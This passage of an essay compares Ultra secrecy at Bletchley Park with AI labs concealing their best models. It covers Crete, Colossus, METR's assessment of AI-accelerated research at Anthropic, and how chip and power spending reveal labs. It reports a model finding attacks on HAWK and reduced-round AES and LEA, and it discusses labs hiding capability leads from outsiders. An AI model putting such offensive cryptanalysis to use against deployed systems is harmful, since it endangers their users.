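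On 12 May, Freyberg's staff issued a paper explaining that the whole German plan depended on capturing the airfields. They attributed this conclusion to earlier German air attacks and to intelligence about German resources in the Balkans. His headquarters evidently could pass on the substance without naming the source. On 16 May, three days after Wavell supposedly condemned the island, Freyberg toured the defences and reported that he expected his troops to give an excellent account of themselves.

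Beevor instead says that Freyberg knew only the cover story, that the reports came from an agent in Athens, and misread them. Beevor and other British historians also say the counter-attack at Maleme on 21 May was delayed because Freyberg misread an Ultra signal and expected a landing from the sea. In NZHistory, Ian McGibbon calls this explanation too simple. Only two battalions were to attack Germans who had been reinforced the day before, and the attack might have failed whatever time it began.

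Ralph Bennett, a Hut 3 officer who wrote some of the signals to Freyberg, observed that historians disagree less about the events than about how the intelligence was used. The rule may well explain why Freyberg moved so few troops after 11 May, but it can't explain why Andrew left the hill or why the neighbouring battalions failed to help him.

### How far Ultra shortened the war

In his 1993 Cambridge talk, Hinsley said Ultra had shortened the war in Europe and the Atlantic by at least two years and probably by four. He seems to have been more cautious in conversation. The British Academy's memoir, *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*, gives his personal view as certainly one year and perhaps two.

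Much of the difference comes from how long the fighting would have lasted after a later invasion of France. Hinsley allowed for a landing in 1946 at the earliest, followed by a slower advance against a better-prepared Germany. When someone in the audience raised the atomic bomb, he agreed that there was quite a high chance the Allies would have dropped one on Germany, but he thought proper counterfactual history could not take that into account. An estimate of when the war would have ended has to take it into account, though, and Richelson's much lower estimate is based on the bomb.

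The military historian John Keegan doubted the value of intelligence more generally. In *Intelligence in War* (2003) he argued that force wins battles and that knowledge only sometimes helps, and he subtitled his chapter on Crete "Foreknowledge No Help". Much in Hinsley's own lecture supports this view. By the battle of Alamein in October 1942, British commanders were receiving a continuous stream of Ultra, but Hinsley thought it influenced the result less than their advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft.

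The Atlantic is a better test because the Admiralty's options for using decrypts changed there. In the second half of 1941 it used them to send convoys around the U-boats, which took little more than a change of course. Evasion worked again when Bletchley got back into the U-boat key in December 1942, after the long blackout. But by March 1943 there were too many U-boats at sea for convoys to avoid them safely, and Allied losses were nearly unsustainable. Losses fell when the Allies had enough escorts, long-range aircraft and better radar to attack the U-boats near the convoys. Ultra made those forces much more effective, but changing course was no longer enough to protect the convoys.

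Ultra was most useful where the Allies needed little military strength to act on it, so it helped little in places like Crete, where they didn't have the strength they needed. Even late in the war, they suffered reverses at Arnhem and in the Ardennes that Hinsley thought they might have avoided by considering Ultra more carefully.

### One model, many narrow advantages

Bletchley needed one kind of machine for Enigma and another for Tunny, and neither could help repair aircraft or plan a convoy. A general AI model can move between tasks this varied without anyone rebuilding it. It can also carry a task through. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could both find flaws in software and write code to exploit them.

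By June 2026 the same model had produced something much closer to an Ultra-style secret. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model found a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Computers use digital signatures to check that a website or message comes from its claimed source. HAWK's designers had built it to withstand quantum computers, and the US standards body, NIST, was considering it as a standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

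HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians knew that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in such a grid would help an attacker who could find it efficiently. They did not know whether HAWK's grid had a symmetry that anyone could find in practice until Mythos Preview found one.

The work was supervised by a single Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and who mostly advised on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. Several copies of the model read the published research, proposed approaches and ran experiments. One copy considered the crucial idea and rejected it as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and the two agreed on the attack after exchanging messages. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours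 and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees.

The attack halved HAWK's effective key size. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic published code that carried out the attack. Larger versions remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security, but HAWK would have lost many of the advantages that made it attractive.

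Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers confirmed that it worked and withdrew HAWK from NIST's competition the next day (The Hacker News, 2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so the attack put no real systems at risk.

If a state had instead found the weakness, kept it secret, and waited for governments and companies to adopt HAWK, it would have had an advantage much like Ultra. The advantage would have worked only against HAWK's users, and only until they switched to another scheme.

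But the state would still have had the model. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to make the best attack of its type on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. The shortened version has 7 of the full cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling, so AES itself remained safe. The model also found a way to recover keys from a version of another cipher, LEA, with 13 of its 24 rounds, in under an hour on a desktop computer. Neither result broke a cipher in use, but they illustrate how one general system can produce separate narrow advantages, some of which might matter a great deal.

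### How general the ability is

Cryptography suits AI models unusually well, because a program can often check whether an attack works. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a better measure of general ability. It tested AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. The agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and human evaluators judged whether each result was at least as good as the freelancer's.

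In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic published a result of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, working at high effort, which is a very fast rise. The projects were chosen to be commercially real and varied, and no machine at Bletchley could do nearly as wide a range of work.

The model still failed on most of the projects. The index also covers only work that a person can deliver as a computer file, and it leaves out jobs that depend on talking to the client or working in a team. A general model could have helped Freyberg's staff to separate the intercepts from the guesswork, plan the movement of troops to Maleme and perhaps make better use of the few wireless sets, but soldiers would still have had to hold the hill.

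In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent, roughly half Fable 5.2's score. So a model can be far ahead of strong competitors across a wide range of paid work, and its owner then has a great deal to gain by selling it rather than hiding it.

### What it costs to hide a general technology

Keeping Ultra secret during the war did Britain very little harm outside the war itself, because decrypted orders to German tank divisions had no commercial or industrial use. The harm was military. To protect the source, commanders passed up opportunities, and the secrecy may have been partly responsible for the loss of Crete.

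An AI lab that hides its best model gives up the income from selling it. It also loses feedback, since customers try a model on problems its makers never thought of and complain when it fails. Even a large staff would struggle to replace some of this feedback. Mythos Preview took a week to find its attack on shortened AES, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The company said it was reaching the limits of its knowledge of cryptography. It consulted academics, and HAWK's designers helped to verify the other result. A lab that kept its model secret would have had to do without these outside experts or swear them to secrecy.

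The country where the lab is based loses something larger, the productivity gains from wide use of the technology. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that with a general-purpose technology such as electricity or the computer, national advantage depends mostly on which country spreads it through the whole economy. People usually focus instead on which country invents it first or dominates the new industry around it. In his view, spreading it matters more because most of the gain in productivity comes from ordinary firms in many industries that learn to use it.

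One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States before the First World War. Germany led the world in chemicals, which looked like the industry of the future. But American firms were better at adopting machine tools and interchangeable parts across many kinds of manufacturing, helped by a large supply of competent but unexceptional mechanical engineers. Ding sees a similar pattern in the late twentieth century, when Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and some computer chips while the United States used computers more widely.

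If Ding is right, a state that keeps a general AI model secret has the invention but gives up most of the benefit. Even a delay of a few months matters, although these technologies took decades to spread. Suppose the yearly benefit of a model starts near zero, grows as firms learn to use it, and levels off at some amount B. Releasing the model d years late shifts the whole curve by d years. Over a long period, the economy loses about d × B, which is d years of benefit at the level it would eventually have reached. With half a year of secrecy, it loses about half a year of the full benefit, even if hardly anyone would have used the model in its first six months.

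That is an upper limit for most real cases. Firms that can't buy the hidden model will buy another lab's, and they can learn much of what they need from using it. The country then loses only the difference between the hidden model and the best one on sale, for as long as that difference lasts. When the difference is small, the country loses little, but it also has little lead to hide.

The lab and its government would also weigh secrecy differently. A lab that keeps a model secret loses customers to competitors and may never get them back. The government may not mind which domestic lab those customers go to, so it might be willing to pay one lab to keep a model secret, as governments pay for weapons that have no other buyer. But the payment would have to be large enough to replace the revenue from a worldwide business.

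### Colossus and the British computer industry

Bletchley did have one secret with possible civilian uses, a machine called Colossus. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office's research station, designed it to help break Tunny, the German teleprinter cipher. Colossus read a message from a loop of paper tape at 5,000 characters a second and used well over a thousand electronic valves to count how often certain patterns appeared. The codebreakers could use the counts to work out the settings of the cipher machine's wheels. The first Colossus was working at Bletchley by early 1944, and there were ten by the end of the war.

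The British government dismantled most of the Colossus machines and kept the project secret into the 1970s. According to a well-known story, Flowers asked the Bank of England for a loan to build a similar machine, and the bank refused because it did not believe such a machine could work. Flowers was not allowed to reply that he had already built ten. Many popular accounts conclude from stories like this that Britain invented the computer and lost its lead by hiding it. Hinsley, too, called Colossus the first computer.

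The computing historians Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley object to that description in *Colossus and Programmability* (2018). Operators could use switches and plugs to choose which patterns Colossus counted, but they could not give it a new sequence of operations, because the engineers had built the sequence into the machine. It was very fast and ingenious, but it was made for one family of codebreaking tasks, and an insurance company could not have used it to calculate premiums. Hiding Colossus therefore did not mean hiding a general-purpose computer.

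Britain's record after the war also counts against the popular story. Max Newman, who had run the section that used Colossus, started a computer project at Manchester University. Alan Turing, who also knew about the machine, designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory. In June 1948 the Manchester team ran the first program stored in a computer's electronic memory, and in 1951 the Manchester firm Ferranti delivered one of the first computers that anyone could buy. Britain was among the leaders for several years while Colossus was still secret. American companies pulled ahead later, helped by a much bigger home market and heavy military funding.

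Secrecy must have done some harm. Flowers knew as well as anyone that large numbers of valves could run reliably, which many engineers doubted, but he could not cite his record to persuade investors. However, the most general lesson Britain learned from Colossus was that fast electronic calculation worked, and Newman and Turing could carry that confidence into their later work without revealing any secrets about Tunny.

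An AI model is harder than Colossus to separate into a secret machine and a general lesson. A lab that hid its model would be hiding the same system that customers would pay for. If Haigh and Priestley are right, Colossus is weak evidence that hiding a technology does much harm, but only because the machine was too specialised to have had many other uses.

### Selling a weaker model and keeping the best one

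A lab may be able to sell a model while hiding its best one. It could release a weaker version to collect revenue and feedback, and reserve the strongest model for a few secret tasks. Competitors would know that the lab was good without knowing how good it was.

Anthropic did something like this with HAWK. It told the designers about the attack in June and everyone else on 28 July. The public could not use Mythos Preview in June, and *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), a cryptography blog post from 29 July, still described the model behind the results as unreleased. For at least four weeks, the company sold other models to the public while it knew something important that it had learned from a restricted one. It had already announced the restricted model and meant to publish the result, but a lab with worse intentions could have kept both secret. The findings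 of December 2026 also came from models that nobody outside could use.

So the method works, and it is probably the most realistic way to hide a large lead in AI. It also costs less when competitors are far behind. If a lab's best model scored 41 per cent on the Remote Labor Index and its competitors' models scored 21 per cent, the lab could sell one that scored 25 per cent and still have the best product. It would lose only the extra money customers would have paid for the stronger model. As competitors improved, the lab would have to release more of its real ability, and its hidden lead would be gone once they reached 41 per cent.

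A lab can easily hide a general lead in AI only while it makes little use of that generality, so it gets only as much from its best model as the tasks it does in secret are worth. If it reserves the model for attacking ciphers, it has a very good codebreaking section, and what it learns will be narrow, fragile and dependent on someone able to act on it, much as Ultra was. It could add tasks such as designing drugs, trading shares or planning military operations, but each one needs people who know the results and customers or commanders who use them. Outsiders would then have more chances to notice that the lab was doing things its public models could not.

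AI research is the main exception. A lab can use its best model to help build the next one without selling anything or sharing the results outside the lab, and the benefit extends to every task the next model can do.

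## Leads that expire and leads that grow

Bletchley also used each success to help achieve the next, much as an AI lab can use its best model to help build a better one. But most of what the codebreakers gained expired within a day, and much of their work went into getting back to where they had been the day before.

### A new key every day

On most army and air force networks, German operators changed their Enigma settings at midnight. A solved key was useless for the next day's messages, so the codebreakers had to choose a new crib, run the bombes again and check the positions where the machines stopped. They solved Red, the German air force's main key, on nearly every day from late May 1940 to the end of the war in Europe, or roughly 1,800 separate solutions.

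Earlier solutions made later ones easier. Codebreakers learned from decrypted messages which stations sent routine reports, when, and in what words, which gave them cribs for the following days. The cribs went stale when Bletchley could no longer read a network, because officers moved on and units changed their routines without the codebreakers seeing it.

German shortcuts helped too. The navy changed its plugboard settings every day but kept the same rotor order and ring settings for two days. A bombe that took 17 hours to test 60 rotor orders could test a single order in 17 minutes, so the second day of each pair was much quicker to solve. In Hut 6, the section that attacked army and air force Enigma, Reg Parker kept records of solved keys and noticed that the Germans were reusing parts of old key lists. After that, the codebreakers could sometimes predict settings before the day began.

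Bletchley also had more machines each year, from one bombe in the spring of 1940 to about 200 British bombes by the end of the war. Decrypts didn't help the factory build bombes faster, though they did help persuade the government to pay for them. In October 1941 Turing, Welchman and two colleagues wrote to Churchill that staff shortages were holding up their work, and he ordered his officials to give them what they needed.

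This kind of growth had a limit, because Bletchley could at best read every message as soon as the enemy sent it. Once it was reading a network promptly, a better method for that network added very little. Hut 3's card index lasted longer than any key, since the name of a division's commander was still useful after the key changed at midnight, but the index needed fresh decrypts to stay accurate.

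### How a model can help to build its successor

A lab can make a better model by training it with more computing power, or by finding algorithms that use computing power more efficiently. Researchers look for such algorithms by thinking of a change, writing the code, trying it on a small model and judging whether the result would hold for a large one. An internal model that writes code well shortens one of these steps, and one that can also plan experiments and interpret the results shortens more. The lab puts the improvements into its next model, which then does this research better.

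Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. A company that automates their work therefore eases its tightest constraint. They expect the resulting "winner takes all" dynamic to tempt companies to reduce outside access to their best systems.

Models have become much better at the component tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than deciding which result is worth looking for, so the benchmark can't show how much faster a lab is moving.

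### A fixed lag and a widening gap

Suppose a leader and a follower travel the same path, with the follower L months behind. In L months, the follower will be able to do whatever the leader can do today. If ability doubles every D months, the leader's best system is always 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower's.

If the follower lags by three months and ability doubles every 12 months, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's is 2^(3/12), or about 1.19. The ratio is 1.41 if ability doubles every six months and 2 if it doubles every three. In each case, the follower gets everything the leader has, including its faster research, three months later.

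Faster progress can therefore widen the capability gap between two labs even when both speed up by the same amount. Suppose the leader's internal model cuts the time its capability takes to double from 12 months to three. Over the next three months, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises from 1.19 to 2. It then stays there, because the follower now has an equally good model and speeds up as well.

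The formula only makes sense for quantities that can double, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, or effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. It doesn't work for percentage scores on a test, since a score of 60 per cent can't double.

A ratio is also a poor measure of how useful a lead is. A model either finds an attack on a cipher or doesn't, so a lead of 1.19 could be decisive in one case even if a lead of 2 would be worthless in another. And many followers lack the money and chips to match the leader's pace.

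The result changes if only the leader accelerates. The table shows where a follower stands a year after the leader speeds up, if the follower starts three months behind and its ability keeps doubling every 12 months.

| Leader's speed compared with the follower's | Capability ratio after a year | Months the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.19 | 3 |
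| 1.3 times | 1.46 | 6.6 |
| 2 times | 2.38 | 15 |
| 3 times | 4.76 | 27 |

When labs progress at different speeds, the usual way of describing a lag is misleading. People often say a lab is so many months behind because its new model matches one the leader had that long ago. In the row where the leader goes twice as fast, the follower's model after a year matches what the leader had seven and a half months earlier. But the follower needs another 15 months to reach the leader's current level, and by then the leader will have advanced further.

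Copying, however, gives the leader a reason to delay release. Suppose a follower does no research of its own but can reproduce any model three months after the leader releases it. The follower is always four months behind if the leader uses each model internally for one month before release, and nine months behind if the leader waits six months. When ability doubles every 12 months, the longer delay raises the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's from 1.26 to 1.68, which may not be worth the lost sales. When ability doubles every three months, it raises the ratio from about 2.5 to 8.

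Real followers also do their own research, so hiding a model stops adding to their lag once they would have matched it without copying. Some ways of copying don't require a released model.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on whether AI is speeding up a lab's research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use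 Anthropic's models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the team agreed on this conclusion.

The evidence METR could publish is a trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

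The figure for models from all developers was 1.4. METR said this number might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw early signs of this.

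An acceleration can have causes other than AI research assistants. Epoch AI, which designed the index, found that the best score across all labs had already started growing 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Around that time, labs turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If Anthropic found another such method in late 2025, part of its acceleration could be a single jump that competitors can also make. METR thought the scores of newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible.

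Readers can't settle the question themselves because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company was worried about imitation, as Szilard had been in 1939, so it made sense to let METR publish the size of the speed-up but not how it came about.

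Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of the METR team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

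The size of the speed-up had also been partly secret. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that the speed-up from AI had not reached a factor of two. It was less certain in a private version, which Brinsa describes. Its best estimate in that version was slightly under two, which it thought was probably too high, though the true figure might still be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

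The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but the company's safety policy set a threshold at twofold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told investors in early November, in a securities filing, that it "may imminently meet" the twofold threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed it.

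METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so none of this shows that the company's lead over its competitors has grown. If other frontier labs have sped up as much, their lag is unchanged and only the capability gap is wider. If Anthropic instead progressed twice as fast as they did for a year, a three-month lag would grow to 15 months. Measuring the lag would require the same kind of access to several labs at once.

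### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their research AI performs, how they allocate computing power and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, sensibly put "leads" in quotation marks, because humans still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

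The change over six months is more informative than the level, as long as the ratings stayed consistent. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by the middle of 2027. That projection extrapolates far from a short series. The share of research that Claude leads also need not track the pace of progress, because the remaining tasks could be the ones that determine how fast everything else goes.

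### Whether a lab would sell such a model

A leader could give away much of its advantage by selling the model that speeds up its research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether labs would do so. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who accepted, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

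Twenty of the 25 gave a clear answer. Ten expected labs to keep models that could meaningfully accelerate AI research for internal use, four expected labs to release them, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or government intervention. Field and colleagues also report that 17 of the 25 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. This seems a weaker prediction, since a lab can hold back more than it used to and still sell a very good model.

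The most common argument for keeping such a model internal, made in 12 interviews, was that selling it would help competitors. In 10 interviews, people said that chips serving customers are not available for research. One former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, in which case customers would have to pay a great deal to outbid the lab's own staff. In six, people raised security, including the risk that outsiders would train their own models on the model's answers (distillation).

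On the other side, money came up in 10 interviews. A startup founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. Government came up in seven interviews, and one frontier lab researcher predicted that the FBI would raid a company that kept such a model to itself. Differences in business model and culture came up in six. In four interviews, people argued that customers could use the model in fields the lab knew little about. In three, they argued that the secret would get out anyway, through departing staff, spies or another group's independent discovery.

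These counts are a better guide to the arguments than to how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues did not choose the researchers at random, and recruited many of them through earlier participants' recommendations. One person identified and counted the reasons, and the team used Claude to help sort participants into the camps.

Events since then give some support to both sides. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026 but was selling a model of the same class by June. A PhD student in the study had expected an outcome in between, where labs sell cheaper models trained on the outputs of a stronger model they never release.

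### Whether computing power and experiments limit the growth

A lab that keeps its model entirely to itself might still not extend its lead, because research needs other inputs besides researchers. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to infer how much faster the people at Anthropic must be working.

Growth in effective compute comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each had contributed one unit a year, doubling the total from two to four while training compute still contributes one would require algorithms to contribute three, so they would have to improve three times as fast. If training compute had contributed only half as much as algorithms, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and causes of the speed-up.

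Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the rate at which they find improvements is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by experiment compute, a standard form economists call Cobb-Douglas. If computing power stays the same, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra arrives at a figure of about 10.

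Cotra means by this that each researcher works as if ten days passed for every day outside, which is better than having ten times as many colleagues. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work by a factor of about 12. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

Cotra takes the calculation as a sign that growth could compound very fast, because a better model will multiply labour again. But in the same calculation the rate of improvement rises only with the square root of labour, so doubling that rate again would take another fourfold increase in labour, and more to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

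The dispute is mainly about how well extra labour can make up for scarce computing power. Under Cotra's assumption, ten times the labour makes discovery about 3.2 times as fast, and enough labour could achieve any speed. A stricter assumption sets the rate at 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute), an average dominated by the scarcer input, with both inputs starting at 1. Ten times the labour then gives a rate of only about 1.8, and no amount of labour could raise it above 2. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of both inputs and computing power is already the scarcer one, extra labour doesn't speed up discovery.

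A comment on a post by Kwa, another METR researcher who has modelled this speed-up, applies similar reasoning to a working day. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding, and each piece of code needs its share of thinking, meetings and waiting. Even if AI makes the coding instantaneous, the researcher's output can at most double. Another commenter reported that they could test more product ideas than before and found good ones about as often.

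METR's central estimate counts against the stricter versions, because a ceiling of 2 is too low if AI is making algorithms at Anthropic improve 2.5 times as fast. But METR did not rule out a true overall speed-up near 1.3, which would be well under that ceiling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding is important, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

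Field and colleagues had already found much the same disagreement in their interviews. Eleven people named computing power as a limit and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The lab researchers had better evidence, but also a stronger incentive to believe in the product.

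Growth accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next one. Suppose each doubling of AI ability lets the lab do research twice as fast, while the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes nine, then six and three-quarters, and an endless series of doublings would fit into four years. In practice, something else would limit the lab first, such as the time a training run takes. If each doubling instead makes research only 1.5 times as fast and the next takes twice as much work, the doublings take 12, 16 and then about 21 months. Progress then slows even though AI is doing more of the work.

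Nobody outside the labs has good measurements of those two numbers. The Decoder reports that even in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, in which models fully build their own successors, the pace still depends on computing power. A lab with far fewer chips than a rival would then move more slowly even if its models were equally good, and it could lose a lead it had won with better ideas.

### Using a lead in private

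Leaving a decrypt unused protected the source but gained Bletchley nothing else, and a day without action usually wasted that day's intelligence. To save a convoy, the Admiralty had to reroute it while the U-boats were still waiting. Doing so put some of Ultra's secrecy at risk, because a U-boat commander could notice that the convoy had not come.

A lab that uses its hidden model for research doesn't have to choose between using its lead and keeping it secret. Its staff run experiments in the company's own data centres, and the result is a better model. When the Allies used Ultra, they diverted ships and sent aircraft to "find" U-boats they had already located. The lab needs no such cover, because its research causes competitors no losses that they would try to explain. It can continue for months, but to gain anything beyond a better model, it would still have to use that model for something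 other than research.

A hidden lead in AI can grow only if the lab keeps developing its models. If the lab stopped and left its best model unused, a follower three months behind would catch up in three months. The lead would expire because rivals improved their own models, unlike Ultra, which expired when the Germans changed their cipher settings.

Outsiders can miss a lot while a lab uses its model this way. METR could date each of Anthropic's models, including those never released, from the day most employees got access to it. Mowshowitz observes that someone who plotted only the released models could have seen a single jump, at Mythos, on an otherwise unchanged trend. The steeper trend becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

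## What spending, chips and company filings reveal

A lab that keeps its best model off the market still can't easily hide the chips and electricity used to train it. AI companies buy their chips from a supplier that publishes its sales, put them in some of the largest industrial sites in the world, and raise the money from investors who want to know how the company will spend it. Bletchley was small and funded by a wartime government, so it left very few signs for an enemy to find.

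### A country house and its aerials

Admiral Hugh Sinclair, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, bought Bletchley Park in 1938 for £6,000, reportedly out of his own pocket. By January 1945, nearly 10,000 people worked there and at its outstations, while Britain's armed forces had about five million people, about 500 times as many.

The cost was even less conspicuous. If each member of staff cost £300 a year, about what a man earned in a factory, the annual wage bill would have been £3 million. Trebling that to allow for bombes, buildings and vehicles still gives less than 0.2 per cent of the roughly £5 billion a year Britain was spending on the war. Parliament approved war spending in large lump sums, so no published account had a line for codebreaking machines.

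A German pilot who photographed the site would have seen a Victorian house near a railway junction, surrounded by huts like those going up all over wartime Britain. In November 1940 a German aircraft dropped bombs on the grounds, and one shifted a hut on its base. The crew was probably aiming for the railway station.

The listening stations employed thousands more people and had fields of aerials, but they revealed little, because a station looks the same whether or not anyone can read the messages it intercepts. All the major powers had them. German commanders assumed that the British were intercepting their signals, and used Enigma for that reason.

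### Chips, power and satellites

The largest cloud computing companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, equivalent to roughly 2 per cent of the US economy, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Some of that money pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of older systems. Epoch AI, which uses a broader count, said AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year.

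Much of this money goes to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. Xinhua put the data-centre share at about 93 per cent, or some $108 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

The chips need a lot of electricity. Analysts often count AI chips in H100 equivalents, after an Nvidia chip from 2022. An H100 draws about 700 watts alone and roughly twice that with the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. A site with 700,000 of them needs about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the biggest AI sites are now on that scale.

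Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, so the buildings need long rows of outdoor fans and chillers, which satellites can photograph. An analyst can count the cooling units, estimate how much heat they remove, and use that to estimate the power supply and the number of chips. The analyst can then check these estimates against building permits and contracts with electricity companies.

Sometimes companies disclose their capacity themselves. OpenAI published the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Epoch also knows a lot about the Colossus data centres of Elon Musk's xAI.

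A rival therefore doesn't need spies to learn that these companies are trying to build the best models they can. A leader might hide that it has a lead, how large the lead is, and how it got the lead. Visible spending is by far the greatest threat to hiding that the lead exists, at least for a programme of this size.

The Manhattan Project shows that a secret project's size does not necessarily give it away. It cost about $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak, yet the German nuclear physicists whom Britain was holding in August 1945 could hardly believe the news of Hiroshima. But wartime censorship protected the project, and there were no satellites to observe its sites.

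The secrecy of the American bomb project also left a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the subject had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it. A frontier lab that stopped releasing models but kept buying chips would make its competitors equally suspicious.

### What a lab tells customers and investors

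Commercial labs also reveal information because they sell products. Competitors can test each new product on the day it comes out and use its price to estimate roughly what it costs to run. Job advertisements show which skills a lab is short of. Customers who try a model early may talk about it, and so may investors who have seen the accounts.

Press reports can be surprisingly accurate. By late 2025 Anthropic had not published any accounts, so Epoch AI relied on the news site The Information, which reported that the company's optimistic projection for that year was $4.5 billion in revenue. The actual figure was $4.585 billion.

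The public learned the true figure because Anthropic wanted to sell shares. A US company that does so for the first time must file a prospectus, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, describing its finances and main risks. Investors can sue if the prospectus misstates or leaves out something important. The company can keep its draft confidential while the regulator reviews it. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft, and *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported the public version on 26 October. Competitors had to wait almost five months to read it.

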